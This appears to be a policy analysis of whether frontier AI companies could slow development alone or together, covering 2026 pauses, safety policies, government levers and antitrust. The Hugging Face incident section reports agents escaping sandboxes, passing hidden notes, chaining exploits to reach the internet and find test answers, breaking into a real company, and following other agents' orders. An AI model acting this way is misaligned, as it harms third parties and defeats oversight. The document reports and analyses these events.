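A company that slows down may lose researchers, who are scarce and can change employers quickly. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. An engineer who wants to work on the most capable model has a reason to leave a company that has stopped building one, and any pay in shares loses value if the company's share price falls. Askell and her co-authors count early access to scarce talent among the advantages of being first. A cautious company might find it easier to recruit the people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, but they asked for international action, which is not evidence that they would stay at a company that slowed down alone.

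Going public adds shareholders who can sell on any trading day. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that this could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. The structure lets directors give up some profit for safety, so SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* seems to go too far in presenting the listing as a choice between the benefit structure and obligations to shareholders. The pressure comes mainly through the share price, since a lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and hire people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) describes investors as increasingly nervous about the sums going into AI.

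Nervous investors might like a joint slowdown. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If all the companies trained fewer large models, each could save money without falling behind. A shareholder could reasonably support that and still sell shares in a company that slowed down alone.

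### What racing costs

Racing alone has the highest score in the first payoff table. That ranking is right only if the company gains more from being ahead than it loses through accidents, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Drug companies also profit from being early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping trials. Askell and her co-authors think this is because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive in established industries.

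If a month's delay costs a $1.5 trillion company $10 billion, shareholders still benefit as long as the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company by more than 0.7 percentage points. If falling behind competitors costs another $16 billion, the reduction has to exceed 1.7 points. An executive who thought current models were dangerous could believe that a month of safety work would reduce the risk by that much, in which case slowing down would be in the company's own interest.

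For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, their estimate fell below 10%. These are opinions about the whole world over five years, so they don't show how much one month at one company would change the risk.

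The calculation also assumes that the danger comes from the company that slows down. If its rival is just as likely to cause the disaster, a month of caution removes only part of the risk, while the company bears the whole loss from the delay. Shareholders also can't lose more than the company is worth, even if an accident does far more damage to everyone else. Askell and her co-authors add that victims are often neither customers nor shareholders, and that courts may act too slowly to influence a fast-moving race.

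Smaller accidents can still slow a company down. After OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

It is less clear that customers will pay for safety. Anthropic, which talks about safety more than its competitors, took in $17 billion last quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. But the Milwaukee Sun attributes Anthropic's growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code, its programming tool, so customers may be paying for capability. Businesses have good reason to pay for a model that won't leak their data or delete their files, but much less reason to pay extra for a developer to delay its next model to protect people who aren't its customers.

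## What has happened when one company held back?

AI companies have held back several times, usually by delaying a release, and in 2026 also by pausing some training. So far, no company has clearly fallen behind because it paused training, and no rival has clearly slowed in response. But those pauses lasted only weeks, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a six-month pause.

| Episode | What the company held back | For how long | What rivals did |
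| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Its first chatbot | More than 6 months | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | GPT-4 | About 7 months | They had nothing as good |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Public access to Mythos Preview | 3.5 months | OpenAI released a model with a similar score |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training | 2 weeks, longer for its largest run | Anthropic paused over its own incidents |
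| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its best models | 11 days | No known pause |

### Before 2026

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022. It used the model for safety research but did not release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the race began anyway. Google, which had kept its own chatbot from the public, announced a competing product about ten weeks later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. So the two companies' restraint delayed the race only until a third was ready. Holding back probably hurt Anthropic commercially, because ChatGPT became the public's default chatbot and Anthropic ended up selling mostly to businesses. It is hard to say how much, since a small company would have struggled to serve anything like ChatGPT's audience.

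OpenAI was slower to release its next model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before the official release on 14 March 2023. (Microsoft had already put the model into its Bing search engine five weeks earlier, where it threatened some users.) The wait spent some of OpenAI's lead but did the company little harm, because no rival matched GPT-4 for roughly another year. OpenAI seems to have been less patient once competitors were closer. By April 2025, according to the technology site The Decoder, it had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4.

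Eight days after GPT-4's release, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company had set that schedule itself. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI within four months. The letter included no way to check whether other companies had stopped, so any company that did would have had to assume it was alone.

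### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted it to a small group because the model was so good at breaking into software. Axios reported that it had found flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers got a similar tool, an effort called Project Glasswing. In the first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Defenders could not patch them that fast. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a close relative of the model to everyone.

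OpenAI did not wait, and its best public model appears to have matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index about two months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos. Anthropic's announcement had more effect on the government than on OpenAI. Axios described the government as jolted into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

There is little sign that holding back Mythos Preview hurt Anthropic financially. Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that the company's annualized revenue had just passed $19 billion in early March, and in May the company put it at $47 billion. Revenue therefore more than doubled on sales of older models while the best one was off the market. It might have grown faster if Mythos Preview had been on sale.

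Anthropic also kept using the model in its own research. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A company that withholds its best model from customers but gives it to its researchers is not slowing the frontier, and may well be extending its lead over other companies. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to this in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that a lab that wanted to slow self-improving AI should let everyone else use its top model and bar itself from using it for frontier research. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he objected that Anthropic asked for one while doing the opposite.

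His rule would hold back research only at the leading company. Rivals could still use the model to catch up and overtake the leader, and the rule would then apply to them. The rule would also have given everyone a powerful hacking tool in April, which conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for restricting the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident in detail. The break-in was mainly the work of a research model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release.

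OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. From May onwards, agents in training got around the isolation and began leaving one another notes in a shared software service. In the July tests, after OpenAI had rebuilt that service, agents combined several newly discovered security flaws to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to their test questions. Many of the questions may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. Some agents recognized that they were attacking a real company and refused to take part. Others hesitated, then went ahead when another agent told them to.

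One OpenAI team had seen the notes in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the notes meant. OpenAI's security staff spotted the activity on 19 July, about a week after the break-in, and the company disclosed its role two days later. It already had a system for monitoring what its models write as they reason, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. If it had been on, it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

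OpenAI blames the way it trained the model, the impossible tasks and the missing safeguards, and does not mention haste. Competition may have contributed, since a company in less of a hurry might have followed up on the warning in May, but OpenAI's account does not establish that.

### The pauses that followed

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Staff moved to security and alignment work during the pause. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and the company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Only some aspects of training had stopped (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and OpenAI kept selling its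 products. Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was in Artificial Analysis's ranking by early September.

Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic was responding to two incidents with its own models, which it had reported in late July, not following OpenAI's example. At most, OpenAI's announcement may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit to a pause.

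OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It then resumed frontier training without any live internet connection.

During the August debate, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the labs were not in a prisoner's dilemma, in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He thought the danger was now great enough that a lab should stop even if it stopped alone, and that each lab that stopped would make it easier for the next. Mowshowitz did not agree that things had reached that point, but wrote that he was much less confident than he had been two weeks before. In terms of the earlier payoff table, Irving thinks that when a rival is racing, racing too has become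 worse than slowing down. That is possible if a company's own models are a large part of the danger, as they were in July, but it is less convincing when the main threat comes from a rival that carries on.

### What the pauses cost

Nobody can observe where OpenAI would be now if it had not paused. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, which included the August pause and almost all of the September one. In early September it was level with Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index. So the damage was not dramatic, but OpenAI could easily have suffered a real loss that these figures don't show.

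One reason is that the measurements are too coarse. A two-week delay amounts to about half a point on Epoch's index. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in September was larger than that and still well within the margin of error. Even if a two-week pause set OpenAI back by the full two weeks, the index would not reliably show it.

Anthropic's pause also makes it hard to tell what OpenAI lost by pausing. If two leading companies both stop for a few weeks, the gap between them hardly changes, however much ground each loses to everyone else. The summer of 2026 was therefore closer to an accidental joint pause than to a test of what happens when only one company stops.

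Companies also choose when to hold back. OpenAI could delay GPT-4 because no competitor was close behind. In 2026 it paused after its agents had attacked another company, when continuing might have led to a second attack and greater losses. The pauses companies choose are therefore likely to set them back less than the ones a safety advocate would ask for. A company that is level with its rival and has had no accident would probably lose more by pausing.

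The evidence counts against the idea that any pause would ruin a company commercially. Anthropic explained that a company that pauses alone could lose its influence to less careful rivals, while conceding that "this situation has not yet arisen". But no frontier developer has tried anything like a six-month stop, which would be about twelve times as long as the August pause.

### Promises that depend on rivals

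In August Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep their companies' promises about when they would stop. In his letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced, he quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic had already withdrawn that promise. All three leading companies now tie at least part of their caution to what their competitors do.

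OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay "more protective" than the other developer's. The last condition is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards. The first is stronger, but it too gets easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous, because one more risky model adds less to the overall risk when a similar one is already available.

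Sanders also quoted OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities, a level OpenAI had just invoked for Astra. The full sentence is narrower than he made it sound, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its own critical standard. OpenAI can continue once it has written and applied that standard.

Google reasons in a similar way. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), called securing models against theft "a collective-action problem", because one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A later clause has practical effect because it helps determine whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to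 release. If similar models with few safeguards are already public, then "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise in this clause to announce when it relies on a rival's carelessness, or to stay more careful than the rival.

In February 2026, on the same day that its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises some safeguards unconditionally, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

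An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay for safety's sake. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. There are two cases:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
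- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Press reports that Anthropic would delay only when it had a significant lead were therefore nearly right, but they left out the second case. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to doing so.

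Neither case covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when the company faces the most pressure to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI are weeks apart on public benchmarks, which few people would call a significant lead. Even if Anthropic were far ahead, it would struggle to get clear evidence about OpenAI's or Google's unreleased models. The first promise therefore seems unlikely to take effect unless one company pulls well ahead and the others can see it.

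There is a reasonable case for the change. A promise to stop alone is worth little if the company will break it under pressure, and the old promise may also have discouraged candor. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy asks for reports on risk and lets the company be franker in them. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Competitors and governments now have reason to discount later promises, including the kind that would make a joint slowdown possible.

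In June Anthropic made a broader conditional offer, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were reliable ways to check that other frontier developers had slowed down. It asked only for the world to have the option of a pause, though Fortune (2026) reported the offer as a call for an industry-wide one. It wanted any pause to involve several well-resourced labs in several countries stopping under the same conditions, with agreed rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. It wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 five days after making the offer.

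Anthropic's offer is what a company would make in a stag hunt, but it is also very easy to make while no one can check compliance. OpenAI's August pause did not meet the terms because no outsider had verified it and no Chinese lab had joined. A smaller offer, such as matching any OpenAI pause that an outside inspector confirmed, would have tested Anthropic's sincerity sooner, although lawyers would have had to consider whether such a deal was legal.

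### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that one careful company can lead others to adopt its practices, an effect Amodei calls the "race to the top". By succeeding, such a company shows that careful practices are commercially viable, and its competitors copy them to avoid losing staff, customers or goodwill. As evidence, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the people Anthropic hires come because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

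This is one executive's account of his competitors' interest, and it does not show that they adopted anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them, so other companies may overestimate how much these practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the effect is usually good.

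The companies' documents provide better evidence. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks within about eight months. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its new safety reports parallel Anthropic's. Embedded evaluators may be another example. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors about a month after Anthropic's evaluators started work. But the White House had also been pressing the industry for similar steps, so Anthropic's example cannot be the whole explanation.

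Companies that adopt these practices spend some money and give up some privacy, but they don't lose months of progress. There is no comparable sign of companies copying one another's delays. Looser terms can also spread. OpenAI had a clause about careless competitors ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy around the same problem.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic has to race to lead by example, and that its rivals respond to the racing as well as the example. Amodei admits part of this, writing that the strategy works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes the trade has been worth it, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic does this only sometimes, and that even its best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.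 If he is right, spreading those practices is a weak reason to speed up the field.

Both men accept that a company in second place can still push others to raise their standards, but Amodei thinks it has less influence there. A company deciding whether to slow down alone could therefore expect to keep some influence after losing first place, though neither man estimates how much.

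## Who could actually decide to spend the lead?

At present, nobody can decide to spend the lead. The president can get a company's best model taken off the market in one evening, but he has no tested power to make every company train more slowly. Congress could create that power but hasn't.

Anyone who wanted to spend the lead would need four things:

- **Authority** over every frontier developer, because a slowdown that leaves out a company near the front mostly changes who is in front.
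- **Knowledge** of what the developers are building, including models they have not released.
- **Willingness** to accept a smaller lead.
- **The ability to keep a promise**, so that a company that slows down can count on the same rule binding its rivals six months later.

### The companies themselves

The leading company can decide to stop at any time, but judging by Epoch AI's scores, that would delay the frontier by only about three weeks. It also has trouble making promises that others will believe, since Anthropic has already withdrawn a promise to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind.

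Anthropic and OpenAI together would do much better. On the same scores, they could stop advancing the frontier for about five months before Google and China's Moonshot caught up. After that, a pact would need at least four companies, one of them Chinese. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see the other's unreleased models or punish the other for cheating, and an agreement between them might break antitrust law.

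### Suppliers and investors

Chip and cloud companies could enforce a pace that someone else set, because every frontier developer depends on them. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which is enough to notice a very large training run but not to tell what the resulting model can do. If a law capped the computing power that each developer could use for research, suppliers could report violations and cut off the offender.

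The companies that supply computing power are unlikely to cap it, because they profit when AI companies move fast. Cutting Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion by a tenth would cost its suppliers about $90 billion. Some suppliers are also rivals. If Google cut Anthropic off in the name of safety, few people would believe that was the reason. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it would be much harder for another supplier to slow Google down.

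One supplier, Amazon, helped bring about a restriction in June 2026. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by prompting the model, not by watching what Anthropic ran in Amazon's data centres. After learning of their report, the government, rather than Amazon, forced the model off the market.

Investors have less control than suppliers. They can vote for directors or sell their shares, but founders hold voting control at Google and Meta, and outside shareholders know little about unreleased models. An investor who owns shares in all the companies has some reason to prefer a joint slowdown, because gains that one company makes at another's expense roughly cancel out in that investor's portfolio. But the same investor could lose a lot if a slowdown lowered share prices across the market, since Axios attributes about 40% of the stock market's value to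 "the AI narrative". Shareholders also can't make lasting commitments, because they can sell at any time.

### The employees' statement

Employees know more about unreleased models than any outsider, and the companies can't yet do without them. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. It had 1,324 when Willison wrote about it a few days later.

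The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company, which uses LinkedIn for the number of staff:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
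| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz called xAI conspicuously missing from the signers' employers, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists it among them, so a few of its staff may have signed later.

The statement said that society "may need the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a deliberate slowdown do not exist. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said of the signers he had spoken to, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

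There is a good argument for asking only for the option to slow down. A slowdown needs ways to check compliance and a government able to run it, and both take time to build. If the danger becomes obvious before anyone has started building them, the choice will be between a bad slowdown and none. Asking only for the option also let people sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future.

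That breadth came with ambiguous wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, complained that the statement was far too soft. Phrases such as "emerging risks" could refer to today's hacking incidents or to human extinction, and a politician could easily endorse the statement while thinking only of hacking. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct.

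It is also unclear how far employees drove the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. It therefore seems more like a request from the industry than a revolt against management, which makes it stronger evidence that the companies would accept government help and weaker evidence that employees would defy them.

The signers did not threaten to strike or resign if the government did nothing. If they had all walked out, Anthropic would have lost about a tenth of its staff and Google DeepMind about a fiftieth. The company with the most worried employees would have slowed down the most, and the national lead would have passed to companies whose staff worried less. Employees therefore have much the same collective action problem as their employers.

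### States and Congress

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, which, like New York, has passed laws on frontier models. On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" and urged the labs to coordinate on pacing (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

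A state can't promise that its rules will last, however, because the federal government may override them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another firm, Pillsbury, reports that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily block some state AI laws.

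Congress has the strongest claim to authority. It could require every developer to report what it is training, let an agency set limits, and penalize any developer that doesn't comply. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down, so a company that slowed down to comply could expect its rivals to remain bound too. The agency would still need enough technical staff to know whether its limits made sense.

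Congress lacks the willingness, or at least the speed, to set a common pace. No law that would do so is close to passing. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a bill that takes a year to pass will govern models that can handle tasks eight times as long as those its drafters had in mind. So the law would probably have to let somebody adjust the pace, instead of fixing it in the text.

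### What existing law lets the president do

The president's main legal levers over AI companies are the Defense Production Act, export controls and government purchasing. Congress created all of them for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains its main powers. The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly. It can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. A separate part of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in an order that made AI companies report on their training and safety tests,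 but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government could conceivably use the act to set a common pace for AI companies. The reporting power would let it find out what companies were training. The allocation power, which it once used to ration aluminum and copper, might let it ration computing power for AI research. But government lawyers would have to argue that slower American AI promotes the national defense. Rozenshtein notes that courts are skeptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous text, and the less an order resembles buying existing products, the harder it is to defend.

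The government can't use the Defense Production Act to take over a company's data centres, because the power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the act's remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill to extend them by five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) found that the administration was still directing the act's money to a gas pipeline in late October, but that doesn't show whether the act's powers to compel companies are still in force.

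The president can use government purchasing to influence companies that want government business. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Days later, Lawfare reports, the administration instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned it across the government.

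A president could use the same leverage to reward caution, by buying only from companies that kept to an agreed pace. So far the government has used it to demand fewer restrictions. The threat may also be too weak, since Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled in the three months after the ban.

The administration has also built a system for testing new models. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted by the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026) in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. An earlier draft would have asked developers for access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The version he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days.

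The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the National Security Agency decide which models have hacking skills dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government early access to these models and let it help choose the first users. On mandatory licensing, the order says only that nothing in that section authorizes it, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the order as barring it. Other laws might still authorize a licensing requirement, and the Commerce Department relied on one of them ten days later.

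### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

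Commerce did this with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

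Both authorities depend on treating the use of a model as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but not the model's parameters, and Commerce has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service that its export rules do not cover. The government's best reply is probably that foreign developers could distil the model. The essay finds this unconvincing and calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein had thought the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but he wrote that before the letter became public. A customer sued on 23 June.

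The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass had made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models could find the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This claim rests on Anthropic's own tests, but the government has published nothing to contradict them. If the tests are right, the order took an American model off the market and left a Chinese model available that could find the same flaws.

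On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

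OpenAI's restrictions began before Fable 5 came back. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 partners got access at first, and Quartz (2026) quotes Altman telling staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

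OpenAI could have refused this request. A White House official later said that "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose its best product after, by Sacks's account, turning down a similar request. OpenAI had also been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic, so fear was probably not its only reason for agreeing.

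### Stopping one company and pacing them all

For about five days at the end of June, the government was restricting the best new models of the two leading companies at once. This did not amount to spending the lead, because the restrictions limited who could use the finished models without limiting the training of the next ones. Google, Meta and xAI were also free to release whatever they liked.

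Withdrawing one model also has little effect on the frontier. While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores almost as high on Epoch's index. Customers could switch to it, so the order hurt Anthropic and may have helped its main competitor.

An official who has reason to think a model is dangerous can stop it with a letter, but setting a common pace for all companies would take more. The government would need to choose a quantity to limit, such as the computing power used for research, and find a way to measure it inside every company. It would also have to decide what conditions would end the slowdown. Companies would need to know all this in advance, because a developer that expects sudden orders aimed at individual companies has a reason to release quickly and stay on good terms with the White House.

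Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the standard used against it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it across the industry. But if Commerce sent the same letter to every company, American staff could still train new models. The letters could slow research by locking out foreign researchers, though Rozenshtein points out that these may be the people needed to fix the problem, and that the United States depends on foreign talent for its lead.

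The president also can't easily promise that a slowdown will last. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and his Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of model parameters. The department's own June order lasted 18 days. A company that slowed down on a president's word would have to consider that the next president could reverse the policy, and that the same president might do so within a month.

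The table rates each candidate as of December 2026.

| Who | Authority over all developers | Knowledge | Willingness | Ability to keep a promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company | Only over itself | Its own models | Only on conditions | Weak |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | Over most of the lead, for about five months | Their own models, not each other's | Both want the option | Weak without outside checks |
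| Chip and cloud suppliers | Indirect, by cutting off computing power | Amount of computing, not capability | Low, since they profit from speed | Good only if a law binds them |
| Investors | Weak | Little | Mixed | None, since they can sell |
| Employees | None | Good inside their own company | Many want the option, few call for a pause | None so far |
| State governments | Partial | What they can make companies report | Some legislators are willing | Good until Washington overrides them |
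| Congress | Full, if it passes a law | Little now, but it can require reports | Not yet shown | Strongest |
| President | Strong over one company, untested over all | Growing, but mostly voluntary and about hacking | Low for pacing | Weak |

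## When may competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Any AI company may slow down on its own, and rivals may generally test models together and share information about dangers. If rivals agree to slow down, a US court could well rule the agreement illegal without considering their reasons for it, unless a statute requires or protects the slowdown. No court has ruled on such an agreement between AI companies, so this prediction is based on older cases, chiefly one about college football and one about engineers.

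### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal for companies to restrain trade by contract or conspiracy. Every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business. Courts therefore read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without weighing any justification.

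Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that an informal understanding is enough, and that in a criminal case prosecutors need not prove that anyone acted on it. Two companies that agreed to pause could therefore have broken the law even if neither kept to the agreement. A company that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, even if it watches its rivals closely and expects them to pause too. When OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in the summer of 2026, each said it was responding to its own incidents, which section 1 allows.

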